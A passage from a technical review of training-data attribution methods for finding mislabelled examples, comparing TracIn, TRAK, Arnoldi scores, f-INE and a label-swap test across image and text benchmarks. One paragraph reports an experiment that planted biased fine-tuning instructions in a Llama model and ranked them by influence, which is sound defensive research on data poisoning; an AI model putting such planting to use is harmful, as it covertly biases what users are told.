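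Curvature did help with language. Schioppa and colleagues trained a German-English translation model on clean data, then took 4,096 of the training sentences and shuffled the translations of 256 of them. With 20 directions, the Arnoldi score found the mismatched pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 and an average precision of 0.544. Twenty random projections of the gradient reached only 0.852 and 0.280. Restricting the Arnoldi score to the last three layers lowered its AUROC to 0.837, so the last-layer shortcut can hurt detection. For the fine-tuned image classifier, however, including more layers made detection slightly worse, and the Arnoldi score barely beat random projections.

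They also tested the score on naturally occurring errors. Paracrawl is a collection of 100 million German-English sentence pairs from the web, many of them mistranslated or not in the right languages. A model trained on all of it scored 17.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Training on only the 10% of pairs with the lowest Arnoldi scores raised this to 30.8, and the 10% with the lowest projected gradient norms gave 28.6. The lowest 1% of Arnoldi scores gave just 19.6, so a low score does not mean that an example is useful. Those sentences were perhaps too simple for the model to learn much from.

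Results on MNIST do not carry over to harder images. When Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10% random label noise, the Arnoldi score and the norm of the final model's randomly projected gradient both had an AUROC of only about 0.62. TracIn with five checkpoints reached 0.90, but its average precision was just 0.43.

Kim and colleagues proposed a different final-model score, GEX. It continues training briefly, saves several versions of the network and averages the squared change in each example's loss. It needs only the loss of each example, not its gradient, and reached an AUROC of 0.997 and an average precision of 0.983. Kim and colleagues argue that scores quadratic in the gradient fail because they merge correctly and incorrectly labelled examples into a single hump instead of two. Having two humps matters for choosing a cut-off automatically, but a score can rank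 examples well without them. On MNIST, TracIn's scores formed a single hump and still had an AUROC of 0.97.

### Learned weights for groups of parameters

Weighting all layers equally and using only the last one are both arbitrary choices. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) learns a weight for each group of parameters, such as a layer, without needing any known errors. It ranks the training examples by their influence on a set of query images, then adjusts the weights to increase the ratio of the average top-k score to the overall size of all the scores. Giving less weight to layers whose scores are mostly noise increases this ratio. Learning the weights typically takes less than a minute once the gradients are available.

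The researchers trained ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16, a transformer for images, on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet and mislabelled 10% of them for the detection test. They applied the weights to the final model's gradient norm and to TRAK, a score that combines randomly projected gradients with an estimate of curvature. The table also gives the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well a method predicts the effect of training on different data. To compute it, they retrained each network on 100 random halves of the data and predicted each retrained network's output by adding up the influence scores of its training examples. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, so a perfect method would score 1.

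| Network and score | LDS | AUROC for wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, gradient norm | 0.11 | 0.544 |
| ResNet-18, gradient norm with learned weights | 0.24 | 0.615 |
| ResNet-18, TRAK | 0.17 | 0.597 |
| ResNet-18, TRAK with learned weights | 0.23 | 0.677 |
| ViT-B/16, gradient norm | 0.10 | 0.713 |
| ViT-B/16, gradient norm with learned weights | 0.18 | 0.836 |
| ViT-B/16, TRAK | 0.15 | 0.801 |
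| ViT-B/16, TRAK with learned weights | 0.17 | 0.835 |

The weights helped in all four cases, but even the best ResNet-18 result is far below the MNIST figures. The detection results may also be somewhat optimistic. The researchers divided each example's self-influence by the sum of its highest influence scores, and chose the number of scores that detected wrong labels best (10 for ResNet-18, 100 for ViT-B/16). Someone auditing real data could not choose the number this way because they would not know which labels were wrong.

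### f-INE: influence as a statistical test

Two training runs on the same data give different networks, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. *f-INE* (2025) therefore measures how easily one could tell, despite this randomness, whether an example was in the training data.

To compute self-influence, the algorithm makes two measurements after each pass through the data. One is the average similarity between the example's gradient and the gradients of a random batch that includes the example. The other uses a batch without it. A second network supplies a baseline, which the algorithm subtracts to remove trends that any training run would show. After many passes there are two collections of numbers, and the algorithm looks for a threshold that separates them. If a share α of one collection and a share β of the other fall on the wrong side, the influence is

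μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With 16% errors on each side, μ is about 2, as for two normal curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. The algorithm reports the largest μ over all thresholds.

On MNIST with 20% random label noise, f-INE's recall was on average 0.05% higher than TracIn's, effectively a tie. Its recall was 3.83% higher than that of influence functions and 13.85% higher than TRAK's. On CIFAR-10, it again tied with TracIn and beat influence functions by 14.04% and TRAK by 10.21%. The ties with TracIn are unsurprising because a batch that includes the example also includes its similarity to itself, ‖g‖², so the gap between the two collections depends largely on the quantity that TracIn adds up.

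f-INE also scales to language models. The researchers added 50 instructions with answers biased against Joe Biden to the fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, and scored each instruction by its influence on test questions about him. More than 60% of the biased instructions were in the top 20% of f-INE's ranking, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. Unlike self-influence, these scores depend on the choice of test questions, so the search only works for someone who already suspects what the bias is about.

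### Fragile estimates, usable rankings

*f-INE* also shows that small changes in training can change a score. It compares two training runs of a small network on part of MNIST, which differed only in that two images of the digit 1 swapped places in the training order. One of these images had a high influence when it came first and a much lower one when it came second. Influence functions, TRAK and TracIn also selected noticeably different sets of influential examples across random seeds.

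*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* summarises work by Basu and colleagues (2020) and Bae and colleagues (2022), who found that influence estimates in deep networks often disagree with the actual effect of deleting training examples. The reasons include random starting points, loss surfaces with many minima and the details of the training procedure. Koh and Liang had reported a good match in 2017, but for their neural network they continued training from the existing parameters after each deletion, so their check left out the randomness of a fresh training run.

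This is a serious problem for predicting the effect of deleting a particular example. It is less serious for finding wrong labels, because examples stay in the same order if all their scores are ten times too small. Garima and colleagues detected wrong labels only to compare influence methods, and did not claim that their method was the best detector.

The results for learned weights support the distinction. With the plain gradient norm, ViT-B/16 has a slightly lower LDS than ResNet-18 (0.10 against 0.11) but a much higher AUROC (0.713 against 0.544). Within each network, scores with a higher LDS mostly detect errors better, but a method can predict the effects of training data poorly and still find many wrong labels. This comparison calls for some caution because LDS measures influence on other images, while detection uses each image's influence on itself.

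Instability in individual scores can also average out over a whole dataset. When Kim and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 measurement for TracIn with random projections, the AUROC varied by only about 0.001. A mislabelled example may move thousands of places in the ranking between runs without changing the share of errors near the top, as long as others move the opposite way. But the choice of training run can still determine which errors someone sees if they only have time to inspect a few hundred examples.

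## The claim that self-influence measures instability

The usual reason for expecting wrong labels to have high self-influence is that no other examples support them. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, December 2025) argues instead that self-influence measures how easily an example's influence scores change when the training data change, and that mislabelled examples tend to have unstable scores. They present this as the first theoretical justification for using self-influence to find anomalies, but their theorem does not involve labels. Their score found planted errors in CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.970, but this result depends on a detail that they describe in two different ways.

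### TRAK

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much each training example contributes to a prediction by reducing the neural network to a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. It uses the output function f = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of an example's label. The cross-entropy loss −log p then equals log(1 + e^(−f)), the loss of a two-class logistic regression, even when there are more than two classes. Near the trained parameters, f is approximately linear in them, so its gradient φ can serve as the input vector.

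TRAK shortens these gradients by random projection and applies Pregibon's approximation for deleting an example. Park and colleagues found that the leverage correction in the denominator and the weights in V made little difference, so they left both out. The influence of training example i on the prediction for z becomes

φ(z)ᵀ(Σⱼ φⱼφⱼᵀ)⁻¹φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ).

The last factor is close to 0 when the model gives the recorded label a high probability and close to 1 when that probability is low. The full method also averages over several networks, each trained on a random part of the data, and shrinks the scores so that small ones become zero.

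Li, Li and Chen use a shorter formula:

TRAK(z, zᵢ) = φ(z)ᵀQ⁻¹φ(zᵢ), with Q = (1/n) Σⱼ φⱼφⱼᵀ + λI.

It omits the factor 1 − pᵢ and adds a constant λ that keeps Q invertible. They call an example's score with itself, φᵀQ⁻¹φ, its self-influence. This is n times the ridge leverage of φ with penalty nλ, so "gradient leverage" is a more exact name. It approximates the standard self-influence gᵀH⁻¹g only if φ is the gradient of the loss and Q is a good substitute for the Hessian.

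### Distances between training sets

Li, Li and Chen define stability by how much a score could change if the training data followed a slightly different distribution. They measure the difference between distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total work needed to turn one into the other. Work is the share of the data that moves, multiplied by how far it moves. In a set of 50,000 images, moving one image by a distance of 100 takes 0.002 units of work (100/50,000), and so does moving every image by 0.002. The perturbation set contains every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance ε of the training data.

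This leaves open how to measure the distance between two examples. With the Euclidean distance between their gradients, TRAK looks extremely fragile. As with leverage, a small move in a narrow direction, where the gradients hardly vary, can change the score a great deal. Li, Li and Chen therefore use what they call the natural distance,

d(z, z′) = √[(φ − φ′)ᵀQ⁻¹(φ − φ′)],

which is a Mahalanobis distance between gradients. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the eigenvalues of Q, which measure the spread of the gradients in each direction, ranged from 0.0001 to about 27. A step of Euclidean length 1 therefore has a natural length of 0.19 in the widest direction and 100 in the narrowest.

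### The Lipschitz bound

The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the most its value can change per unit of distance. Li, Li and Chen bound it in whitened coordinates, where each gradient φ becomes Q^(−1/2)φ. In these coordinates, the natural distance is ordinary distance, a TRAK score is a dot product, and gradient leverage is a squared length.

Let u, v and w be the whitened gradients of a test image, training example i and any other example. Extra weight on the other example changes Q, and this changes the score uᵀv at the rate −(uᵀw)(vᵀw), plus a term that does not depend on w. The effect therefore varies with S(w) = (uᵀw)(vᵀw), whose gradient is

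∇S = u(vᵀw) + v(uᵀw).

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, so neither term is longer than ‖u‖‖v‖‖w‖. If R is the length of the longest whitened gradient in the training set, then

L ≤ 2R‖u‖‖v‖,

where ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ are the square roots of the two gradient leverages. To first order, a change of ε in the training distribution moves the score by at most εL, which gives the interval uᵀv ± εL.

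In their abstract, Li, Li and Chen write that self-influence "equals the Lipschitz constant governing attribution stability". Their theorem gives only an upper bound on this constant, and the square root of an example's gradient leverage is one factor in that bound. The exact constant, over all w of length up to R, is R(‖u‖‖v‖ + |uᵀv|). It is at least half the bound, and equals the bound only when u and v lie along the same line.

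A straight line fitted to points at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 illustrates the gap. With φ = (1, x) and λ = 0, gradient leverage is five times ordinary leverage, so it is 1.9 at x = 1 and 4.6 at x = 10. For a prediction at x = 10 and the training example at x = 1, the score is −0.8, the bound is 12.7 and the exact constant is 8.1.

A factor of two would matter little, but L also measures only absolute change. The score can be at most ‖u‖‖v‖, so for every training example the bound is 2R times the largest possible score. Doubling v doubles both the example's scores and the amount they can change. An example with high gradient leverage can have large scores that change by large amounts, but the bound gives no reason to think that its scores are less stable relative to their size.

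The same product of square roots also appears in a bound on the error from random projection. In *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) study scores of the form gᵀF⁻¹g′, where F is a curvature matrix, with a ridge term added before inversion. They prove that, with enough random projections, the error is at most a small constant times √(gᵀF⁻¹g) × √(g′ᵀF⁻¹g′). The product is a natural scale for errors in any score of this form, so its appearance in a bound is not specific to changes in the training data.

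The bound also holds the trained parameters fixed, so only Q changes, whereas retraining would change the gradients too. It does not cover the effect of training order that *f-INE* demonstrates, because reordering the images leaves the training distribution unchanged. The Wasserstein distance is then zero, and the bound allows no change.

### What the certificates compare

Li, Li and Chen certify the order of two scores if their intervals do not overlap. They certified 68.7% of the pairs with the natural distance and none with the Euclidean distance, for which L was 76 times as large. But the TRAK scores at the centres of the intervals are the same under both distances. The natural distance allows only much smaller moves in the narrow directions, where the scores are most sensitive. If every example moves a natural distance of ε in the narrowest direction, it moves a Euclidean distance of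 only 0.01ε. The improvement therefore comes from choosing different perturbations, and TRAK itself is no more stable.

They attribute the Euclidean failure to deep networks' uneven features, which amplify changes in the narrowest direction by a factor of 10,000. This factor is exactly 1/λ for the λ of 0.0001 they added to Q. If λ had been ten times as large, the factor would have been about 1,000.

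They also derive that the Euclidean constant should exceed the natural one by a factor of order √κ, where κ is the largest eigenvalue of Q divided by the smallest. With 50,000 images, √κ was about 520 and the measured ratio of the two constants was 76. In a second experiment with 5,000 images, √κ was lower, at about 430, but the ratio was 3,015.

Test images unlike any in the training set can have enormous gradient leverage, so the algorithm caps it at twice the largest value among the training images. Li, Li and Chen call this conservative, but the cap makes the interval narrower than the theorem requires, so the guarantee no longer holds for images whose leverage is capped.

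A certified order can also be wrong. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) prove that, for models with fewer parameters than training examples, TRAK's linear approximation can introduce an error as large as the influence it estimates, although large influences remain distinguishable from small ones. In a simulation with three classes and 200 parameters, they compared examples' influence on their own predictions with their influence on unrelated ones. The 5th percentile of the first group was 1.66 times the 95th percentile of the second. In TRAK's estimates, this ratio was 1.42 with 150 random projections but 0.42 with 20, where the two groups overlapped.

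### Does the score use the label?

Li, Li and Chen define φ in the main text as the gradient of the network's output and in the appendix as the gradient of the loss. Only the loss is certain to depend on the recorded label. If φ ignored the label, gradient leverage could not find random label errors, because any score that ignores the label has an expected AUROC of 0.5 on them.

They trained only the final layer, which makes the alternatives easy to compare. Let x be an image's 512 features plus a constant. The layer has 513 weights for each of the ten classes, or 5,130 in total, and φ is ten copies of x, each multiplied by a number for its class.

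| φ is the gradient of | Multipliers of x | What gradient leverage measures |
|---|---|---|
| The output for one fixed class | 1 for that class, 0 for the others | How unusual the image is, whatever its label |
| The output for the recorded class | 1 for the recorded class, 0 for the others | How unusual the image is among images with the same recorded label |
| TRAK's log(p/(1 − p)) | 1 for the recorded class, −pₖ/(1 − p) for each other class k | How unusual the image is in combination with its label and the model's alternatives |
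| The loss | pₖ − yₖ for each class k | The same combination, with more weight on labels that the model rejects |

The loss gradient equals TRAK's gradient multiplied by −(1 − p), the factor that Park and colleagues keep outside φ. The model classifies the frog photograph as "frog" with 90% probability. Changing its label to "cat" makes the squared length of the multipliers about 160 times as large with the loss gradient, but only about 1.6 times as large with TRAK's gradient.

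Both conventions are in use. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* writes TRAK entirely in terms of loss gradients. For two-class models, Park and colleagues instead choose an output that depends only on the input, so the labels could affect leverage computed from its gradient only through their effect on the trained network.

Li, Li and Chen probably used the loss gradient, since the appendix gives an explicit formula for it under the implementation details. If they chose the wrong labels at random, their result also rules out a label-free φ. The image features came from a network trained on ImageNet, so they cannot encode the corrupted CIFAR-10 labels, and an AUROC of 0.970 is more than 100 standard deviations above chance.

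We cannot tell these two definitions apart from the eigenvalues of Q. The multipliers pₖ − yₖ always sum to zero, so the loss gradients have no spread in 513 of the 5,130 directions, and the smallest eigenvalue of Q must equal λ, as the amplification factor of 10,000 implies. But TRAK's own multipliers also sum to zero, so its definition gives the same smallest eigenvalue.

### The detection experiment

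For the detection test, Li, Li and Chen corrupted 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels and trained only the final layer of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The ranking by gradient leverage had an AUROC of 0.970 and an average precision of 0.796, and its top 20% contained 94.1% of the corrupted labels. The mean score of the corrupted images was 5.12 times that of the others, so the corrupted tenth of the images accounted for about 36% of the total score.

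To connect this result to the theorem, they argue that mislabelled examples do not follow the process that generated the data and therefore lie in sparse regions of feature space. This premise is not part of the theorem, and it fails for features computed without the label, because relabelling a frog photograph as "cat" does not move it to a sparser region. The premise is more plausible for loss gradients, because few frog photographs push the model towards "cat". But such an example is unusual largely because the model gives its label a low probability, which the loss already measures, so the stability theorem is not needed to explain its high score.

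How sparse these regions are also depends on the type of noise. If 500 of the 5,000 frogs in CIFAR-10 have wrong labels spread evenly over the other nine classes, about 56 are labelled "cat". Under pairwise noise, all 500 could be labelled "cat".

Li, Li and Chen also deleted the examples that their version of TRAK ranked highest. On MNIST, this raised the test loss 2.1 times as fast as deleting random examples, which suggests that the deleted examples were useful. On CIFAR-10, deleting the top-ranked examples did not consistently lower accuracy. They suggest that the top-ranked CIFAR-10 examples often include outliers, difficult cases and mislabelled images.

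The detection experiment uses one dataset and one noise rate and tests no rival detector, so it doesn't show whether gradient leverage finds errors better than ranking by loss does. The set-up favours both methods because the image features have an average leverage of only about 0.01. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the model's prediction for its own image, and the error signal stays large.

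Training the whole network can remove this advantage, which may be why two gradient scores computed from the final model reached an AUROC of only about 0.62 in Kim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test. Li and colleagues found that once the network has learned to predict the wrong labels, neither the loss nor self-influence computed from the final model still separates them from the right ones.

Tests with random errors may also fail to distinguish between methods. *Integrated Influence* (2025) took 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, flipped 10% of the labels at random and ranked the images with several attribution methods, which all had similar AUROCs. In the experiment by Li, Li and Chen, ranking the same images by their loss would show how much the leverage part of the score adds, and would take almost no extra computation.

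## What happens once the model has learned the wrong labels

Both the loss and self-influence depend on how badly the model predicts the recorded label. Early in training, the model usually predicts a wrong label badly, so both scores are high and can reveal the error. If training continues long enough, the model learns to predict that label too, and both scores shrink.

### The error signal fades

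Suppose a two-class model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.1 early in training and 0.99 at the end.

| Probability of the wrong label | Loss | Size of the error signal | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

As the model learns a wrong label and its predicted probability for that label rises from 10% to 99%, the loss falls by a factor of about 230 and, with fixed features, the squared gradient norm falls by a factor of 8,100. A correctly labelled example predicted with 99% probability has the same loss and the same error signal, so neither quantity distinguishes the wrong label from the correct one.

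Including the Hessian does not restore the signal once the model has learned the wrong labels. If a two-class logistic regression gives every recorded label a probability of 0.99, all examples have the same squared error and the same weight in the Hessian. Ranking by self-influence then gives the same order as ranking by leverage, which cannot find random errors unless the features encode the labels.

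Models rarely fit all labels equally closely, however. In a logistic regression trained by gradient descent, if N identical images share a label and a feature that no other image has, each one's error signal late in training is roughly proportional to 1/(Nt), where t is the training time. A lone wrong label can therefore have an error signal of 0.01 when each correct label in a group of 100 has one of 0.0001. The model predicts both labels with at least 99% probability, but the wrong one still ranks higher. A rare image with a correct label also shares its feature with few or no others, so its score is similar to that of the wrong label.

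### Correct labels first, wrong labels later

Networks tend to learn correct labels before wrong ones. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measured this delay in multilayer perceptrons (plain fully connected networks) with 20% to 80% of the labels wrong. After five epochs (passes through the training data), the networks predicted the true class for 96% of the mislabelled examples at 20% noise and 83% at 80% noise. They predicted the wrong label for at most 3%. They began to learn the wrong labels around epochs 10 to 12, had learned half of them by epochs 18 to 23, and had learned 96% to 98% after 200 epochs.

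Training accuracy on mislabelled examples can fall before it rises, as *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) found at several noise rates. An untrained network matches some wrong labels by chance and loses these matches as it learns the true classes.

The network goes on to learn the wrong labels because of how the gradient changes during training. According to *Mitigating Noisy Supervision Using Synthetic Samples with Soft Labels* (2024), correctly labelled examples dominate the gradient at first. As the network learns them, their error signals shrink and the mislabelled examples come to dominate instead. The large gradients that make wrong labels easy to find therefore also train the network to predict them.

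Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, tracked this change using the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which the last-layer gradients spread. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, the effective rank rose while the network was learning the wrong labels, peaked around epoch 52 and then fell. They scored each example by how much its removal lowered the effective rank. At the peak, 95 of the 100 highest-scoring examples had wrong labels, but the AUROC over all scored examples was only 0.68. Later in training, wrong labels became less concentrated among the highest-scoring examples. They prove that the scores vanish once removing any single example barely changes the relative sizes of the gradients along different directions.

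### The same networks after 2 and 40 epochs

In November 2026, Li and colleagues measured how much detection worsens when training continues well past peak test accuracy. They fine-tuned two networks pretrained on ImageNet, the transformer ViT-S and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T, and saved copies after 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 epochs.

The wrong labels came from human annotators, web searches and symmetric noise. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N attach annotators' labels to the CIFAR images, which have 10 and 100 classes, and CIFAR-10H supplies labels from individual annotators. The web data were food photographs labelled with search queries. The researchers trained two networks on each of eleven sets of labels, in which about 5% to 60% of the labels were wrong, and ran each of the 22 settings five times. After 40 epochs, the networks predicted 99% to 100% of the wrong labels in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N.

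The table gives the AUROC for ViT-S on 5,000 training images.

| Score | 20% symmetric, CIFAR-10 | Noisiest CIFAR-10N labels (about 40% wrong) | 60% symmetric, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100N (about 40% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, epoch 40 | 0.929 | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0.799 |
| Self-influence, epoch 40 | 0.912 | 0.747 | 0.734 | 0.797 |
| TracIn, five checkpoints | 0.985 | 0.934 | 0.842 | 0.920 |
| Loss, epoch 2 | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.992 | 0.932 |

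Self-influence stayed within 0.03 of the plain loss in all 22 settings, and its average was slightly lower (0.827 against 0.838). The early loss beat TracIn in seven of the eight settings where Li and colleagues report both, although it uses one checkpoint instead of five and needs no gradients. The early loss reached 0.992 at 60% symmetric noise, so a high noise rate does not by itself prevent detection.

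The final model was even less informative on text. The researchers fine-tuned three language models (RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Qwen3-1.7B) on news articles with human labelling errors. They also fine-tuned the first two on three standard language tasks with 40% symmetric noise. Across these nine settings, self-influence had an average AUROC of 0.556, barely above chance, compared with 0.760 for TracIn. For DeBERTa on the news articles, self-influence scored 0.474, slightly worse than a random order.

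The self-influence in this study is TracIn with a single checkpoint, computed on some layers of the last four blocks. It does not include the Hessian, so the study does not test the exact formula.

The networks also lack batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a layer's values using averages over a batch. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) found that, after training with 1% or 5% noise, mislabelled examples had clearly larger gradient norms in networks with batch normalisation but were harder to distinguish in networks without it. Batch normalisation does not guarantee strong final-model scores, though, since Garima and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found weak ones in ResNets, which normally include it.

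### Where the gradient falls instead of how large it is

Li and colleagues propose a score that ignores the size of the gradient and compares how it is spread over the parameters. For an example with gradient g(y) under label y, they take the absolute value of each entry and divide by the sum:

q(y) = |g(y)| / ‖g(y)‖₁.

The gradient allocation is the absolute value of each gradient entry divided by the sum of the absolute values of all entries. If a gradient has the entries 0.9, −1.8 and 0.9, the allocation is 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. If fitting the label shrinks the entries to 0.01, −0.02 and 0.01, the allocation stays the same.

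The label-swap test then has three steps:

1. For each class c, average the allocations of the examples recorded under c. This gives a class mean μ_c.
2. Compute the example's margin, m(y) = cos(q(y), μ_y) − max cos(q(y), μ_c), where the maximum is over the other classes and cos measures how similar two patterns are. The example itself does not count towards its own class mean.
3. Take the most similar other class a, recompute the gradient as if a were the label, and flag the example if m(a) > m(y).

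The difference m(a) − m(y) serves as the score for ranking. The test needs no trusted set and no tuned threshold.

The test should work because a layer's gradient has two factors, the layer's input and the error signal. A cat labelled "dog" combines inputs typical of cats with an error pattern typical of the label "dog", so its allocation matches neither class well. Changing the label to "cat" makes both factors match that class. In settings where the true class is known, the class the test proposed for a wrong label was correct 39% to 93% of the time.

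Only part of this argument holds when there are two classes. The gradient is then the error pₖ − yₖ for one class times the gradient of the difference between the two outputs, so changing the label changes only the gradient's sign and size. The allocation removes both, so the swap adds almost nothing, although the test can still compare an example with the two class means. On the two text tasks with two classes, the label-swap score averaged 0.68, compared with 0.76 on the others.

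Both steps in the definition of the allocation matter. On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, the AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.784 without the division and to 0.765 when the researchers kept the signs. The choice of layers also matters, as the average AUROC over the 11 ViT-S settings was 0.958 with four blocks and 0.654 with the classifier layer alone. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to fitting, which changes the final features more than the activations of earlier blocks.

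The next table compares average AUROCs. The feature margin is the same margin computed from the final features instead of gradients. For the pairwise noise, the researchers changed 40% of the labels in each affected class to one similar class, for example from "truck" to "automobile".

| Score | 22 image settings | Nine text settings | Pairwise, CIFAR-10 | Pairwise, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
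| Label-swap, final model | 0.949 | 0.723 | 0.992 | 0.935 |
| Feature margin, final model | 0.888 | 0.578 | 0.956 | 0.796 |
| Loss, final model | 0.838 | 0.564 | 0.809 | 0.590 |
| Self-influence, final model | 0.827 | 0.556 | 0.822 | 0.584 |
| TracIn, saved checkpoints | 0.935 | 0.760 | 0.909 | 0.709 |

The label-swap score beat every other final-model score in all 22 image settings and all nine text settings, but did not differ significantly from TracIn in either group. TracIn was better on human labels with few errors, such as CIFAR-10H (0.962 against 0.900 for ViT-S), while the label-swap score was better under heavy symmetric noise. Pairwise noise on CIFAR-100 hurt TracIn badly, probably because the wrong labels in each class reinforce one another.

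On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, the test found 72% of the wrong labels in the fitted ViT-S, and 97% of its flags were correct. Listing the images whose prediction differs from the label found 1% of the wrong labels. The share of examples that the test flags equals the noise rate times recall divided by precision. Here, 39% of the labels were wrong and the test flagged about 29% of the examples. For a fitted model, recall is usually lower than precision, so the flagged share is a lower bound on the noise rate in those cases.

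Removing the flagged examples and retraining raised test accuracy in all 22 image settings, by 11.6 percentage points on average. The largest gain, from 48.1% to 94.7%, was for ViT-S at 60% symmetric noise. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than two points.

The test uses only 2K + 4 numbers per example for K classes (24 for CIFAR-10), plus a few per class, so the owner of private data can compute them and send them to an outside auditor. When a decoder was trained to reconstruct images from these numbers, its reconstructions could be matched to the right image among 1,000 only 0.67% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance.

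### Confident learning and its cost

Li and colleagues also compared the label-swap test with confident learning in the 11 noisy ViT-S settings. Confident learning uses held-out predictions, which avoid the problem of fitted wrong labels.

| | Confident learning | Label-swap, final model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC | 0.969 | 0.958 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 85% | 94% |
| Estimated noise rate, as a share of the true rate | 93% | 74% |
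| Test accuracy after removing the flagged examples | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| Extra training | Four models | None |

The difference in average AUROC between confident learning and the label-swap test is not statistically significant. Confident learning did better on CIFAR-10H (0.981 against 0.900), while the label-swap test did better on CIFAR-100 with 60% symmetric noise (0.993 against 0.967). The gap was much larger under pairwise noise, which the averages leave out, with the label-swap test reaching 0.992 on CIFAR-10 and 0.935 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.919 and 0.691 for confident learning.

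Li and colleagues report that confident learning takes about 100 times as long as their label-swap test, 23 minutes on one graphics processor against 14 seconds. But the 14 seconds cover only 5,000 images, while confident learning scores the whole training set of 50,000. The label-swap test takes 146 seconds on the full set, which makes it closer to ten times faster. This comparison also assumes that the trained model already exists. Training ViT-S for 40 epochs took about half an hour, longer than the four shorter training runs for confident learning combined.

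### When to compute the score

Training accuracy can show whether a model has learned the wrong labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that has learned only the correct ones agrees with about 90% of the recorded labels. If its accuracy is near 100%, it has learned most of the errors too, and a low loss or low self-influence is then weak evidence that a label is right.

Scoring examples early in training avoids the problem, but scoring too early is also unreliable. After two epochs, ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T had not learned many of the correct labels on the web food photographs, and fewer than half of the label-swap flags were correct. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) describes the same trade-off for methods that train briefly before selecting clean examples.

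No single epoch works for every model and dataset. Two epochs were enough for most of the pretrained networks above, but the perceptrons began to learn wrong labels around epoch 10. In Bathula and Joshi's experiments, the effective rank peaked at epoch 24 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and at epoch 101 for a small transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

The best epoch can also depend on the score. *LiLAW* (2025) compared epochs 3 and 10 on CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise. The AUROC of EL2N (the length of the error signal) fell from 0.918 at epoch 3 to 0.757 at epoch 10, while that of the gradient norm rose from 0.640 to 0.703.

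People can choose a stopping point without clean labels. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, picked the epoch with the highest accuracy on held-out data that contained the same kind of noise. They found that training can generally stop before the model has learned many wrong labels. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) uses no held-out data. It bases its stopping rule on the observation that a model starts to forget much of its training data when it begins to fit wrong labels.

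Keeping checkpoints makes the choice of epoch matter less. Pickler and colleagues compared the loss at the chosen final epoch with the loss averaged over all epochs up to it. For each score, they inspected as many examples as there were wrong labels and measured the share of wrong labels it missed.

| Dataset and noise | Missed by final loss | Missed by average loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 9.0% | 7.5% |
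| CIFAR-10, 20% pairwise | 13.3% | 15.6% |
| Food photographs with web labels, 18.5% wrong | 43.8% | 36.2% |
| Human Activity, 20% symmetric | 33.9% | 5.5% |

The model for Human Activity, a table of measurements with six classes, had learned many of the wrong labels by the final epoch. Averaging over epochs recovered most of the lost signal. Using a trusted set of 5% of the training examples to choose a better single epoch also recovered most of it, and reduced the misses to 4.7%. Under pairwise noise on CIFAR-10, averaging over every epoch made detection worse. When the researchers used a trusted set of the same size to choose which epochs to average, the misses fell to 7.5%.

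Other recent work also favours averaging or summing scores over training. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) notes that scores fluctuate between epochs and that nobody knows the most informative epoch in advance. *Loss Knows Best* (2026) found that the loss accumulated over training detected annotation errors in videos better than the final loss did, on every dataset and type of error. AUM, which averages the gap between the output for the recorded class and the highest other output, barely changed between epochs 3 and 10 in the CIFAR-100 comparison (0.968 and 0.964). *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020), which introduced AUM, still recommends stopping before the first reduction in the learning rate, so that the network does not memorise the errors.

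The most useful checkpoints come from the period when the loss is falling quickly. On correctly labelled MNIST, Garima and colleagues found that TracIn scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with TracIn computed at every step than scores from the last checkpoint did. They measured influence on test images and did not test how well the scores detect wrong labels.

Regularising the model can keep the error signal large, but only if it stops the model from fitting the wrong labels. Li and colleagues used weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, and their networks still learned nearly all the wrong human labels. Training only the last layer is a stronger restriction, and it probably helped gradient leverage in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Li, Li and Chen.

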